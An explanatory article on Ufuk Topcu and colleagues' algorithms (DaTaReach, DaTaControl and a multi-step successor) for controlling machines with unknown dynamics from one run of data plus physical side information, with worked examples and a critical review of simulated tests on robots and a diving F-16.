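# Ufuk Topcu's work on controlling unknown systems from scarce data and physical side information

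## The problem: learning to control a system from one run

Ufuk Topcu, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, works with Franck Djeumou, Cyrus Neary and others on controlling machines whose equations of motion are partly unknown. Controlling a machine means repeatedly choosing the settings that steer it as it runs, such as the thrust of an engine or the angle of a rudder. Most control methods need either an accurate mathematical model of the machine or a lot of data about it. Topcu and his co-workers study cases where neither is available. They partly make up for this with facts from physics or the machine's design that hold whatever the missing equations are.

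*Learning How to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* (Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) motivates the problem with an aircraft that loses an engine and must keep some degree of control. A model of the intact aircraft now gives wrong predictions, and nobody can restart the flight. The controller must keep flying the aircraft using only the measurements that come in during that flight. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) poses the same problem for any system whose behaviour changes abruptly. In this literature, a trial is one continuous run of a system with no reset, and the data from it form one trajectory.

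Topcu holds an endowed chair in engineering at UT Austin and directs the Autonomous Systems Group there (UT Austin, *Ufuk Topcu*). He also leads the Center for Autonomy at the university's institute for computational engineering (Oden Institute, *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy*, 2026). Djeumou was at Austin when he wrote the papers on unknown systems. He has been an assistant professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute since fall 2024 (Djeumou, *Franck Djeumou*). Neary earned his doctorate at Austin with Topcu as his advisor, according to the Oden Institute, and was a postdoc at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. He is now an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver (UBC, *Cyrus Neary*).

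### The unicycle

Djeumou and colleagues explain their method on a simple vehicle that they call a unicycle. It rolls across a flat floor in the direction it faces, and it can turn. Three numbers describe it at any moment: its position p_x along one axis of the floor, its position p_y along the other, and its heading θ. These numbers are its state. The controller sets two more, the speed v and the turning rate ω, which make up the control input. The speed may lie between −3 and 3 and the turning rate between −π and π radians per second. A dot over a symbol stands for its rate of change over time, and the unicycle moves by these rules:

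ṗ_x = v cos θ,  ṗ_y = v sin θ,  θ̇ = ω

At a heading of zero, all of the speed is along the first axis, and after a quarter-turn, all of it is along the second. The function on the right-hand side takes the current state and control input and returns the rate of change of the state. This function is called the system's vector field, or its dynamics.

Djeumou and colleagues write the vector field in a more general form, ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, where x is the whole state and u the whole control input. The term f(x) is the drift, the motion when every input is zero. The unicycle has no drift, but an aircraft keeps moving with its controls untouched, so its drift matters a great deal. The matrix G(x) specifies how strongly each input acts on each component of the state. For the unicycle, only three of its six entries are nonzero: cos θ, sin θ and 1. The exercise is to steer the unicycle as if f and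 G were unknown.

A cost function scores each step by how well it serves the goal. It takes the current state, the input and the state one time step later, and returns a low value for a good step. Suppose the unicycle faces a target one unit ahead, each step lasts a tenth of a second, and the cost is the squared distance to the target after the step. Driving forward at full speed leaves the unicycle 0.7 units from the target, so the cost is 0.49. The cost is 1 if it stands still and 1.69 if it reverses at full speed.

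Receding-horizon control applies this idea repeatedly. The controller plans a few steps ahead, applies the first planned input, measures the new state and plans again, so that each measurement corrects the errors of the last plan. When the vector field is unknown, the controller cannot compute the next state, on which the cost depends. Djeumou and colleagues therefore plan only one step ahead, arguing that nobody can predict an unknown system accurately for longer. Such a short plan can undervalue inputs that help only later. If the target lies directly to the unicycle's side, a turn brings it hardly any closer within a tenth of a second, and so barely lowers a cost based only on distance. Djeumou and Topcu later extended the planning to several steps.

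### Why a few data points do not suffice

Reinforcement learning can control a system without a model. An algorithm tries inputs, receives a reward for good results and gradually shifts towards the inputs that earned more. Djeumou and Topcu point out that such algorithms often need millions of samples. They need so many because they have to learn from experience what many different inputs do in many different states, and most early attempts fail. In a simulator, the program can put the system back at the start after a failure, but the damaged aircraft gets only one attempt. Some algorithms save data by first learning a model of the system and practising on that, though Djeumou and Topcu judge that these generally perform worse than algorithms that learn without a model.

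The other obvious remedy is to fit a new model to whatever measurements exist. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2020), in *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information*, show with a small example how this can go wrong. Their system has two state variables and no control input, and its vector field is f(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁). Every trajectory is a circle around the origin. A trajectory that starts at (1, 0) runs round the circle of radius 1 for ever. Now take a second vector field,

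h(x) = f(x) + (x₁² + x₂² − 1) g(x),

where g is any function at all. On the circle of radius 1 the bracket equals zero, so h and f agree there exactly, and no measurement along that trajectory can separate them. Off the circle they may have nothing in common. Ahmadi and El Khadir choose g(x) = x and start the two systems at (1.01, 0), one hundredth of a unit further out. Under f the state goes round a slightly larger circle. Under h it runs off to infinity, and a short calculation shows that it does so in about two units of time, before f has completed a third of a lap.

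Even a million noiseless measurements on the circle would constrain g no more than ten would. Determining g requires either taking the system off the circle, which a pilot may be unable to risk, or knowing something about the vector field that did not come from the measurements.

### What one can know beforehand

Side information consists of facts about the unknown vector field that an engineer can write down before any data arrive. Ahmadi and El Khadir represent each fact as a set of vector fields that contains the true one. The true vector field must therefore lie in the overlap of these sets, and the algorithm looks for a good fit only there. In their circle example, knowing that the system conserves an energy would be enough to exclude the runaway h, because such a system preserves areas in the plane of its two state variables and h stretches them near the circle. Many other wrong candidates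 would also conserve an energy, so this fact alone would not exclude them.

Topcu's group relies mainly on Lipschitz bounds, upper limits on how fast a function can change as its argument changes. In the unicycle's G, the entry that turns speed into motion along the first axis is cos θ, whose slope never exceeds 1. Djeumou and colleagues use a looser limit of 1.1. If this entry is known to equal 1 at a heading of zero, then at the same position and a heading of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the bound confines it to between 0.89 and 1.11. The true value is 0.995. At a heading of 1 radian, the bound allows anything from −0.1 to 2.1, which leaves open whether a positive speed moves the unicycle forwards or backwards along that axis. A Lipschitz bound therefore narrows the possible values most near a measurement and less farther away. Djeumou and colleagues assume that the engineer already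 has the bound, and add that it can be estimated from data, though the guarantees are then weaker.

Other facts narrow the range further. A bound on the vector field limits its values over a whole region. For example, the unicycle cannot move along an axis faster than its own speed, so the entry lies between −1 and 1 at every heading, and the range at 1 radian shrinks to between −0.1 and 1. Monotonicity restricts the sign of the slope. As the heading goes from zero to a half-turn, the motion along the first axis per unit of speed only falls, so the slope must lie between −1.1 and 0, where the Lipschitz bound alone allowed −1.1 to 1.1.

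Decoupling means that one state variable has no direct effect on the rate of change of another. The unicycle responds to its controls the same way wherever it is on the floor, so its vector field depends only on the heading. The three components of f and six entries of G could each vary with three state variables, giving 27 unknown slopes. The Lipschitz bounds that Djeumou and colleagues supply already set nine of these to zero, because the turning rate does not directly move the vehicle and the speed does not directly turn it. Independence from position removes twelve more, leaving six.

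An algebraic constraint is an equation or inequality that the state always satisfies. For example, if a weight swings around a fixed pivot on a rigid rod of length ℓ, its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = ℓ². Differentiating gives xẋ + yẏ = 0, which is a condition on the vector field. The position and horizontal velocity then determine the vertical velocity, except when the rod is level. Djeumou and colleagues feed conditions of this kind to a contractor, a procedure that shrinks intervals by removing values that contradict a known equation or inequality. An inequality on the state restricts the vector field only at the boundary of the allowed region. The water level in a tank can't drop below zero, for instance, but it can fall as long as it is above zero. Ahmadi and El Khadir therefore express the condition that the state never leaves a region as a constraint on the vector field at the region's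 boundary.

An engineer often knows part of the dynamics outright. For example, the damaged aircraft's position still changes at a rate equal to its velocity, and gravity still pulls on it. The algorithm of Djeumou and colleagues subtracts any known part from each measured rate of change and treats only the remainder as unknown.

All of this works only if the facts are still true after the change that made the old model useless. The laws of motion remain true, but a designer can no longer safely assume that an aircraft's left and right sides are symmetric once an engine on one wing fails.

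### Earlier work on learning on the fly

Before these papers, Topcu had worked on the damaged-aircraft problem with Melkior Ornik and the mathematician Arie Israel. Their method, myopic control, adds small perturbations to the control input and observes how the system responds. From the responses it builds a linear model valid only near the current state, and uses it to pick the direction of motion that looks best at that moment. They tested the method in simulation on a damaged aircraft that had to avoid a crash. Djeumou and colleagues object that it needs considerably more data than their approach, has no guarantees on computing time, and cannot use the kinds of side information they consider.

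In 2018 the US Department of Defense chose a team under Topcu for a $7.5 million research project on uncrewed aircraft that learn within a single flight. The Cockrell School of Engineering's announcement, *Creating Truly Autonomous Systems is the Goal of New $7.5 Million Engineering* (2018), lists partners at Princeton and Northeastern University, including the mathematician Charles Fefferman. Topcu said there that this kind of learning was "beyond the reach of any single discipline" and required an integrative approach. Israel, also on the team, said his existing algorithms drew as many deductions as possible from sparse data but took a long time to run. The Air Force's research office (AFOSR), which oversaw the project, described its aims in *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly*. The algorithms were to come with verifiable guarantees, and the team was to work out how the strength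 of those guarantees trades off against the amount of data and side information. Topcu returned to the subject in 2026, when he spoke to the Oden Institute about a newer project on certifying machines that keep learning in use. He said the central question is what one currently knows about a system's behaviour, under what conditions and with what confidence.

Ahmadi and El Khadir, both at Princeton, published their framework in 2020. Besides the failed engine, they had in mind the outbreak of a new disease, when few observations exist. They model the unknown vector field with polynomials of limited degree and find the polynomial vector field that best fits the data while satisfying the side information. They treat six kinds of side information: known values at particular points, symmetry, the sign of a component, monotonicity, a region that the state never leaves, and the structure that comes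 from a potential or a conserved energy. Several of these require some polynomial to be nonnegative throughout a region, which is hard to check directly. They therefore use sum-of-squares optimisation, which looks for an expression built from squared polynomials that makes the nonnegativity plain. A computer can find such expressions by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices in which any local optimum is also the global one.

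Djeumou and Topcu object that this approach admits only limited side information and that semidefinite programs are slow to solve, a serious drawback for a controller that must act within a fraction of a second. The approach also produces only one vector field, the closest match to the data within the constraints. Djeumou and colleagues instead compute intervals that are certain to contain the true values of f and G. They use these intervals in two algorithms, DaTaReach, which bounds where the system can go, and DaTaControl, which chooses the next input.

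## DaTaReach and DaTaControl: bounding where an unknown system can go

Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues introduced both algorithms in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (2020), for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u with f and G unknown. Each data point records the state, its rate of change and the control input at one moment of the run. The 2020 version needed exact measurements and a "sufficiently small" time step. In the extended version, Djeumou and colleagues allow measurement errors up to a known size and calculate how small the step must be.

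### Narrowing f and G

A system with one state variable and one input, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, illustrates the method. Suppose an engineer knows that at x = 1, f lies between −1 and 1 and g between 0 and 2.5. The controller applies u = 1, and a sensor measures a rate of change of 2.0, accurate to within 0.1. The sum f + g therefore lies between 1.9 and 2.1. Since g is at most 2.5, f must be at least −0.6, and since f is at most 1, g must be at least 0.9. The upper limits do not change. Djeumou and colleagues call this step "contraction". With several inputs, the algorithm processes their terms one at a time.

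The intervals are still wide, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Suppose the state later returns to 1 while the input is zero, and the sensor reads 0.5, again to within 0.1. The term with g drops out, so f lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The algorithm then goes back to the reading of 2.0 and subtracts this narrower range, which puts g between 1.3 and 1.7. It keeps going through the data until no interval shrinks.

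The extra reading helped because the input had changed. The input must vary enough for the data to reveal its effect, a requirement control engineers call persistent excitation. If the input is zero at every data point, the data contain no information about G. Djeumou and colleagues suggest switching on one input at a time to learn its effect. In their method, poor excitation makes the intervals wider, but they remain correct. The corresponding theorem in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) guarantees a correct result only if the data are persistently exciting and sufficiently dense.

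The algorithm loses some information by storing f and g separately. The reading at u = 1 fixed their sum to within 0.1, but the resulting intervals for f and g allow any sum from 0.3 to 3.5. Even after the reading at u = 0, they allow sums from 1.7 to 2.3.

Noise in the measured state causes another difficulty, because the algorithm evaluates f and G at the measured state while the system moves according to the true one. If the slopes of f and g are at most 1 and 0.5, an error of 0.05 in x can change f + g by 0.075. The error allowance on the rate would then have to grow from 0.1 to 0.175. Djeumou and colleagues assume that the stated allowance already covers this extra error.

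Lipschitz bounds carry the intervals to states that the system has not visited. If [f]ᵢ is the interval for f at data point xᵢ and L_f is the Lipschitz bound, then f(x) must lie in

[f]ᵢ + L_f ‖x − xᵢ‖ · [−1, 1].

Every data point gives such an interval, and f(x) lies in all of them, so the algorithm keeps only their overlap, [f](x). It treats each entry of G in the same way. The result is a differential inclusion, a rule that gives a set of possible rates of change in place of a single one:

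ẋ ∈ [f](x) + [G](x)u.

### Bounding the next state

The reachable set is the set of all states the system could be in at a given later time. DaTaReach computes an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. Suppose the example system is at exactly x = 1.2 and the controller holds u = 1 for a tenth of a second. The distance to the data is 0.2, so f lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and g between 1.2 and 1.8. The state therefore starts out moving at a rate between 1.4 and 2.6. If that rate stayed constant, the state would end up between 1.34 and 1.46.

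The rate can change as the state moves, so DaTaReach adds a second-order term. It first finds a rough enclosure S, a set that the state cannot leave during the step. Here S extends up to about 1.506, and nowhere in it can the rate exceed 3.06. The slope of f + g is at most 1.5 in either direction. The change in rate can therefore shift the end point by at most 1.5 × 3.06 × 0.1²/2, or 0.023, and the next state lies between 1.317 and 1.483. For a constant input and a set R of possible current states, the general formula is

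R⁺ = R + ([f](R) + [G](R)u)Δt + (J_f + J_G u)([f](S) + [G](S)u)Δt²/2,

where J_f and J_G are intervals for the slopes of f and G. To look further ahead, DaTaReach uses R⁺ as the starting set for another step, so the uncertainty accumulates.

Side information narrows these terms. Knowing that f and g never decrease raises the lower end from 1.317 to 1.340. Djeumou and colleagues apply monotonicity only to the second-order term, but it also implies that f(1.2) is at least f(1), which is at least 0.4, and likewise that g(1.2) is at least 1.3. Using these bounds too would raise the lower end to 1.37.

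If the time step is too long, the rough enclosure may not exist. The enclosure has to contain every state the system can reach in the step, but a larger enclosure allows higher rates, which in turn call for a larger enclosure. Djeumou and colleagues prove that this process settles if

√n · β · Δt < 1, with β² = Σₖ (L_fₖ + Σₗ L_Gₖₗ |uₗ|)²,

where n is the number of state variables and |uₗ| is the largest size of input l. For the unicycle, β is about 4.69, so the step must be shorter than about 0.123 seconds. The test used 0.1 seconds. So close to the limit, their explicit formula gives a very large enclosure. It reaches at least 1.6 units in every direction, although the unicycle can travel only 0.3 units in that time. This does limited damage, because the enclosure enters only the second-order term.

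The DaTaReach test used the unicycle. The algorithm bounded the vehicle's path in steps of 0.02 seconds, using 15 data points from 1.5 seconds of random driving. The speed could vary by 0.1 and the turning rate by 0.01 around a planned course. Adding the assumption that position does not affect the dynamics tightened these bounds. Also specifying that the drift is zero and exactly how the turning rate acts tightened them further.

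### Choosing the input

DaTaControl must choose the input u before the next state is known. The formula for the reachable set contains products of u with itself. These make the search for the best input nonconvex, so a solver can return an input that is only locally best. DaTaControl therefore replaces one factor of u in each product with the full range of allowed inputs. This makes the set somewhat larger, but its limits depend linearly on u. In the example, if inputs from 0 to 1 are allowed, the next state lies between 1.214 + 0.103u and 1.286 + 0.197u.

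Suppose the goal is to minimize the squared distance between the next state and x = 1.4. Djeumou and colleagues offer two convex problems for choosing u. The optimistic problem assumes the next state will be the best one in the set. Any input from 0.58 to 1 puts 1.4 inside the interval, so these inputs all tie with a squared distance of zero. The idealistic problem picks one point in the set for each input and treats it as the prediction. If that point is the midpoint, the prediction is 1.25 + 0.15u, and the best input is 1. Weights determine which point the algorithm uses, and the researchers chose them at random in the unicycle test.

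If there is a wall at x = 1.45, the idealistic controller still chooses u = 1 and expects to stop at 1.4, but the state could reach 1.483. Keeping the whole interval clear of the wall would require an input of at most 0.83. The set is certain to contain the next state, but the controller plans for a single trajectory inside it and does not guard against the others. A pessimistic version would minimise the worst cost over the whole set. Djeumou and colleagues mention this version only in a remark, noting that it leads to a semidefinite program.

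They do prove a suboptimality bound for convex quadratic costs, which limits how much worse the controller's cost can be than the best cost attainable with known dynamics. The bound is roughly the width of the predicted set times the steepest slope of the cost over that set, so more data and richer side information tighten it. Strictly, the theorem compares the best attainable cost with the cost predicted by the optimistic or idealistic problem. The cost actually incurred may differ from that prediction, but the width of the set also limits this gap. In the example, the bound is about 0.062, while even the worst possible next state under u = 1 has a cost of only 0.007.

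The idealistic problem also takes little computation to solve. It is a single quadratic program with limits on each input, whereas the optimistic problem needs four such programs for the unicycle, because both of its inputs can be positive or negative. By Djeumou and colleagues' formula, preparing the idealistic problem for the unicycle with ten data points takes about 2,700 elementary operations, before any side information is included. The number of operations grows only linearly with the number of data points.

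### Simulated tests

Djeumou and colleagues compared DaTaControl with four other methods of control from data:

- SINDYc fits the dynamics with as few terms as possible from a library of candidate functions.
- DeePC plans several steps ahead directly from recorded inputs and responses, using a theory built for linear systems.
- C2Opt skips the dynamics and approximates the unknown cost, assuming that it is smooth and that its gradient can be measured.
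- CGP-LCB also models the cost directly, as a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), and tries the input whose cost could plausibly be lowest.

Overall, they report that DaTaControl was three to five orders of magnitude faster and reached the goal with at most a third as many interactions with the system. On a linear aircraft model, however, it was two orders of magnitude faster than DeePC.

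In the unicycle test, the vehicle had to drive to the origin after collecting ten random data points while moving away from it. Without noise, DaTaControl arrived in fewer steps than the other methods. SINDYc got stuck near the origin, even though its library contained the unicycle's true equations. DeePC needed extensive tuning, and the settings that worked from one starting point failed from others. DaTaControl also coped better with noise.

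The second system was a linearised model of a Boeing 747 in landing configuration. To imitate damage to the horizontal stabiliser, the researchers added nonlinear terms that made the pitch rate erratic. The controller had to bring the pitch angle to a set value, using time steps of 0.01 seconds. On the undamaged, linear model, DaTaControl was more accurate than DeePC when data were scarce and equally accurate when they were plentiful, while CGP-LCB failed to stabilise the pitch. On the damaged model, SINDYc and DeePC failed when there was noise. The researchers left out C2Opt because it needs the gradient of the cost function, and CGP-LCB because it was too slow.

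The third was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two thrusts as inputs. DaTaControl reached both a set horizontal speed and a set height, whereas SINDYc and CGP-LCB failed. The step was again 0.01 seconds, slightly above the limit of about 0.0086 seconds that the step-size condition gives when applied to all six variables and the full range of thrust. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the algorithm can also search for an enclosure directly, so the sets may still have been valid.

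In these comparisons, DaTaControl had the advantage of Lipschitz bounds and other side information, which the other methods mostly cannot use. The tests therefore measure the combined value of the side information and the algorithm.

### Where the Lipschitz bounds come from

The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz bounds being correct. In the example, suppose that f(1) = 0.5, that g is always 1.5, and that f rises with a slope of 3, above the assumed limit of 1. Both sensor readings at x = 1 would be the same as before, but starting from 1.2, the state would reach 1.503, outside the interval that was supposed to contain it.

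Djeumou and colleagues call their bounds loose. The equations of the simulated systems make it possible to check:

| System | Term | True limit on slope | Supplied bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | effect of speed on motion along an axis | 1 | 1.1 |
| Quadrotor | effect of thrust on acceleration | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | drag on velocity | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Quadrotor | drag on rotation | 0.38 | 0.9 |
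| Boeing 747 | effect of thrust on pitch rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The drag terms have a comfortable margin. For the input terms of the unicycle and the quadrotor, the margin is only 10 to 13 per cent, and for the aircraft's main input term it is zero. That term's slope comes entirely from the simulated damage. The controller was therefore given in advance exactly how strongly the damage could make the effect of thrust vary, which a pilot who had just lost part of a stabiliser would not know.

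Much larger bounds would be safer but would make the predictions less precise. Doubling both bounds in the example widens the interval for the next state from 0.17 to 0.30. For the unicycle, raising the bound from 1.1 to above about 1.35 would also violate the condition for a step of 0.1 seconds.

Several later methods still assume a known bound. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known Lipschitz constant, though not a tight one. The method in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) also needs at least one such constant, so by the paper's own account it is not completely model-free.

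Shafa, Meng and Ornik (2025), in *Reachable Predictive Control*, return to the problem of controlling a system with data from a single run after an abrupt failure. They too assume known local bounds, which they consider mild because physical limits restrict how sharply a machine can respond. DaTaReach encloses every state that the system might reach, whereas their method steers only towards states that the system can certainly reach under any dynamics consistent with the bounds. In simulation, a vehicle crossed dirt, gravel and grass without hitting an obstacle and kept its speed between 2.2 and 2.8 metres per second. Each planning round covered 0.1 seconds and took about 0.081 seconds to compute.

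Others estimate the Lipschitz constant from data. The procedure in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) draws a batch of data-point pairs, records the steepest slope among them and repeats this many times. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and uses it to estimate the largest possible slope. According to *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), such estimates converge to the true constant only in the limit, and with limited data they typically hold only at some confidence level. Keslin (2026), writing about random simulations in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that unless every point has been sampled, data can give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant but not an upper one, because the function may be steeper between the sampled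 points.

A single run makes this worse because its data may come from a small region. If the unicycle has only driven at headings between 0 and 0.1 radians, the observed slope of speed's effect along the first axis never exceeds 0.1, a tenth of the true limit.

Covering the whole region with measurements would help, but Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten values per variable make 1,000 states for the unicycle and a million for the quadrotor, before counting the inputs. The system would also have to start from each of these states, so Samari and colleagues consider such methods suited mainly to simulators. Structural knowledge can reduce the need for data. For instance, if the dynamics are known to be linear, one sufficiently varied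 trajectory is enough. For some monotone systems, in which a trajectory that starts ahead of another stays ahead, monotonicity can replace the Lipschitz bound.

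## One trial: simulated robots and an F-16

DaTaControl plans only one step ahead, and it assumes the rate of change depends linearly on the control input. Djeumou and Topcu removed both limits in an algorithm they presented at the 2022 Learning for Dynamics and Control conference. They also added side information suited to robots. They tested the algorithm on three simulated robots and a simulated F-16 in a steep dive, using data from the ongoing trial to control each machine.

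### A wider class of systems

The new algorithm handles dynamics of the form

ẋ = f(x) + Σₚ gₚ(x) u^[αₚ],

where f and every gₚ are unknown and u^[αₚ] is a known product of powers of the inputs, such as u₁² or u₁u₂. Such terms matter for aircraft because, for example, the drag from a deflected control surface can grow roughly with the square of its angle. They complicate the learning very little. The controller chose the inputs itself, so u₁² is just a known number at each data point, and contraction narrows the intervals for f and each gₚ as before. For systems outside this class, Djeumou and Topcu suggest a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function by a polynomial. To keep the guarantee, the intervals would then also have to allow for the error of that approximation.

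The motion of a jointed robot follows the equation

M(q)q̈ + b(q̇, q) = h(u) + J_c(q)ᵀF_c,

where q lists the positions of the body and joints. The mass matrix M(q) describes how strongly the robot resists acceleration in each posture. The term b collects gravity, passive forces and the effects of the robot's own motion, h(u) is the push of the motors, and the last term is the effect of contact with the ground. An engineer who knows the masses and shapes of the parts can calculate M(q). The algorithm can then use its inverse as a known factor and treat only the forces as unknown.

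Physics also restricts the contact forces. The ground can push a foot but can't pull it, and Coulomb's law of friction limits the sideways force to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. If that multiple is 0.5 and the foot presses down with 100 newtons, the sideways force is at most 50 newtons. The contractor removes force values that break these rules.

### Planning several steps ahead

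The new planner minimises the total cost over several steps, so it can choose an input that helps only later. Suppose the unicycle's target lies one unit directly to its side. A quarter-turn at full rate takes five 0.1-second steps, and three more steps of driving bring the unicycle within 0.1 units of the target. This progress counts in an eight-step plan but not in a one-step plan.

The drawback is that uncertainty accumulates along the plan. In the earlier one-variable system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, starting at x = 1.2 with u held at 1, the interval for the state is 0.17 wide after one step, 0.42 after two and 0.79 after three, although the state would typically move only about 0.2 per step. The intervals for longer plans soon become too wide to be useful, so the horizon has to be short.

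Even with known dynamics, finding the best sequence of inputs is usually a nonconvex problem. Djeumou and Topcu replace it with a series of convex ones:

1. Like DaTaControl, the planner picks one trajectory inside the reachable sets as its prediction, for instance the one through the midpoints.
2. Starting from a guessed sequence of inputs, it replaces the prediction and the cost with straight-line approximations around that guess.
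3. It finds the inputs that minimise the approximate cost. They may differ from the guess only by a limited amount, called the trust region, because the approximation is accurate only nearby.
4. It recalculates the cost of the new inputs without the straight-line approximations. If the two costs are similar, it accepts the inputs and enlarges the trust region. Otherwise it keeps the old inputs and shrinks the region.
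5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solution settles. As before, the controller then applies only the first input and plans again.

Because the dynamics are uncertain, the slopes in step 2 are also intervals. In the one-variable example, raising the input by one unit moves the next state by 0.12 to 0.18, ignoring second-order effects. The linearised equations can also conflict with the limits on the state, leaving the solver without a solution. The planner may therefore violate these equations, but it incurs a heavy penalty for doing so.

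To illustrate the trust region, suppose the cost is the squared distance to x = 1.4 and the midpoint prediction for the next state is 1.25 + 0.15u. At u = 0, the cost is 0.0225 and falls at a rate of 0.045 per unit of input. If the trust region lets the input change by 1, the straight-line approximation gives a cost of −0.0225, which is impossible for a squared distance, while the recalculated cost is zero. A planner that rejects this step and halves the trust region gets an approximate cost of zero and a recalculated cost of 0.0056, a much closer match. Rejected steps use only computing time, because the planner tries them on the predicted trajectory before anything is sent to the machine.

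The procedure improves a plan by small changes, so it can stop at a local optimum. For example, if a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, an initial plan that goes left may never change into one that goes right, even if the right-hand route is shorter. Djeumou and Topcu describe the plans only as approximate solutions to the control problem.

They also prove a suboptimality bound for the whole plan. Let C\* be the optimal cost with known dynamics and Ĉ the optimal cost with the trajectory picked in step 1. For a plan of N + 1 inputs,

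|C\* − Ĉ| ≤ L_c (w_{N+1} + 2w₁ + 2w₂ + … + 2w_N),

where L_c is a Lipschitz bound on the cost of one step and wₖ measures the width of the reachable set k steps ahead. The intermediate widths count twice because each intermediate state ends one step and begins the next.

More data and side information tighten this bound, as they do the one-step bound. However, the sets in this formula cover every allowed input, so part of their width comes from the choice of input. If g is about 1.5 in the one-variable example and the input may lie between 0 and 1, that choice alone can shift the next state by about 0.15. This width would remain even if the dynamics were known exactly, so the bound as stated never falls to zero. The bound also compares optimal costs, so it doesn't limit how much the planner loses by stopping at a local optimum.

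### Reacher, Swimmer and Cheetah

The three robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that reinforcement learning researchers often use. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that must bring its tip to a target. Swimmer is a chain of links that propels itself through a fluid, and Cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Djeumou and Topcu compared their algorithm with D4PG and SAC, two reinforcement learning algorithms from 2018 that learn without a model. They trained well-tuned 2020 implementations of these algorithms on ten million interactions with the simulated robots.

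Each test episode lasted 1,000 time steps, and the results are averages over 100 episodes. The new algorithm learned from scratch in each episode, using at most 1,000 data points, while D4PG and SAC had been trained before the tests. Djeumou and Topcu plot the average reward at each time step on a scale from 0 to 1 and call their algorithm's performance comparable to that of the other two. The published paper shows the rewards only as curves, so it does not quantify the remaining gaps.

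On Reacher, only the comparison with SAC is informative. Djeumou and Topcu shortened the simulator's time step to suit their algorithm, and D4PG could no longer learn the task. They attribute its failure solely to this change. SAC still worked with the shorter step.

Reacher needed no side information beyond the Lipschitz bounds. Swimmer and Cheetah also needed the mass matrix. Without it, the reachable sets were so large that the algorithm failed to learn to control either robot. For Cheetah, Djeumou and Topcu say more side information can further improve performance.

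The algorithm also had the cost function, which MuJoCo supplies, and calculated its slopes numerically. It could therefore work out the cost of a plan before trying it. D4PG and SAC had to learn from experience which actions earned rewards.

### The F-16 dive

The fourth test used a detailed F-16 simulator with 13 state variables and four control inputs. The aircraft starts at low altitude with its nose pointing steeply down, and the controller must pull it out of the dive before it hits the ground. In an earlier test of this kind, DaTaControl prevented a collision using measurements from the dive and elementary laws of physics, as Djeumou describes in *On-the-fly, data-driven reachability analysis and control of unknown systems*.

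In the 2022 test, the algorithm had the equations that govern any rigid body in flight but not the aerodynamic forces and moments, which depend on the particular aircraft. For example, the speed along the direction of the nose changes at the rate

rv − qw − g sin θ + F_u/m.

The first two terms come from the aircraft's rotation and its sideways and vertical speeds, and the third comes from gravity. In a vertical dive, the pitch θ is −90 degrees, and gravity alone adds about 9.8 metres per second to this speed every second. The last term is the unknown aerodynamic force F_u divided by the mass. The controller therefore had to learn during the dive how its inputs affected the aircraft.

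Djeumou and Topcu report that their algorithm avoided the ground, while SINDYc and the simulator's built-in controller both crashed. The built-in controller is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which sets the inputs in proportion to the deviations from a chosen flight condition. Engineers usually design an LQR with a linear model of flight near that condition, and a steep dive is far from ordinary flight. The test also included a neural network trained in advance for the task, which Djeumou and Topcu do not list among the failures. The experiment thus shows that their algorithm could save the aircraft without such training, but it does not rule out that other controllers could save it too.

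SINDYc received the same noisy measurements. Its library contained polynomial terms in the state variables up to degree six, sines and cosines, and the products of all these with the inputs. If the library covered all 13 state variables, it had 27,132 polynomial terms before multiplication by the inputs. SINDYc was at least a hundred times slower than the new algorithm, which computed each input within the simulator's control time step. Much of this advantage may come from the rigid-body equations, because the new algorithm doesn't have to search for terms they already provide.

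### How far "one trial" holds

In each test, the algorithm learned from a single run, but it also used 1,000 data points to estimate the Lipschitz bounds. In the robot tests, Djeumou and Topcu collected these points before the controlled run began. Including them doubles the total to 2,000 points, which is still far fewer than ten million.

For a damaged aircraft, when the data were collected matters more than how many points there are. Data from before the failure no longer describe how the aircraft flies, and the damage may have made its dynamics change more sharply with the state. New data take time to collect. At 100 measurements a second, 1,000 points would take ten seconds, and the published plots of the F-16 dive cover only 15 seconds.

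The estimated bounds may also be too small. Djeumou and Topcu write that they "under-estimated" the bounds in the robot tests, which undermines both the reachable sets and the suboptimality bound. Underestimates can make control look easier, since they narrow the predictions. Safe bounds would widen the predictions, and the failures on Swimmer and Cheetah without the mass matrix show that wide predictions can make the algorithm useless. The tests are therefore evidence that the controller performs well, but they don't confirm its guarantee.

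It is reasonable to assume that the mass matrix of an undamaged robot is known. But if the robot loses part of a leg, the matrix changes, and the algorithm would be using the wrong one. The F-16's rigid-body equations remain more accurate after damage, but they include the aircraft's mass and its resistance to rotation, which change if a large part breaks off.

The algorithm also needs measurements of how fast each state variable is changing. A simulator can supply these directly. On a real machine, accelerometers measure some of them, but a computer may have to calculate others from successive readings. This magnifies errors, and larger errors widen the algorithm's intervals. If each speed reading is accurate to within 0.01 metres per second and readings arrive every hundredth of a second, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by 2 metres per second squared.

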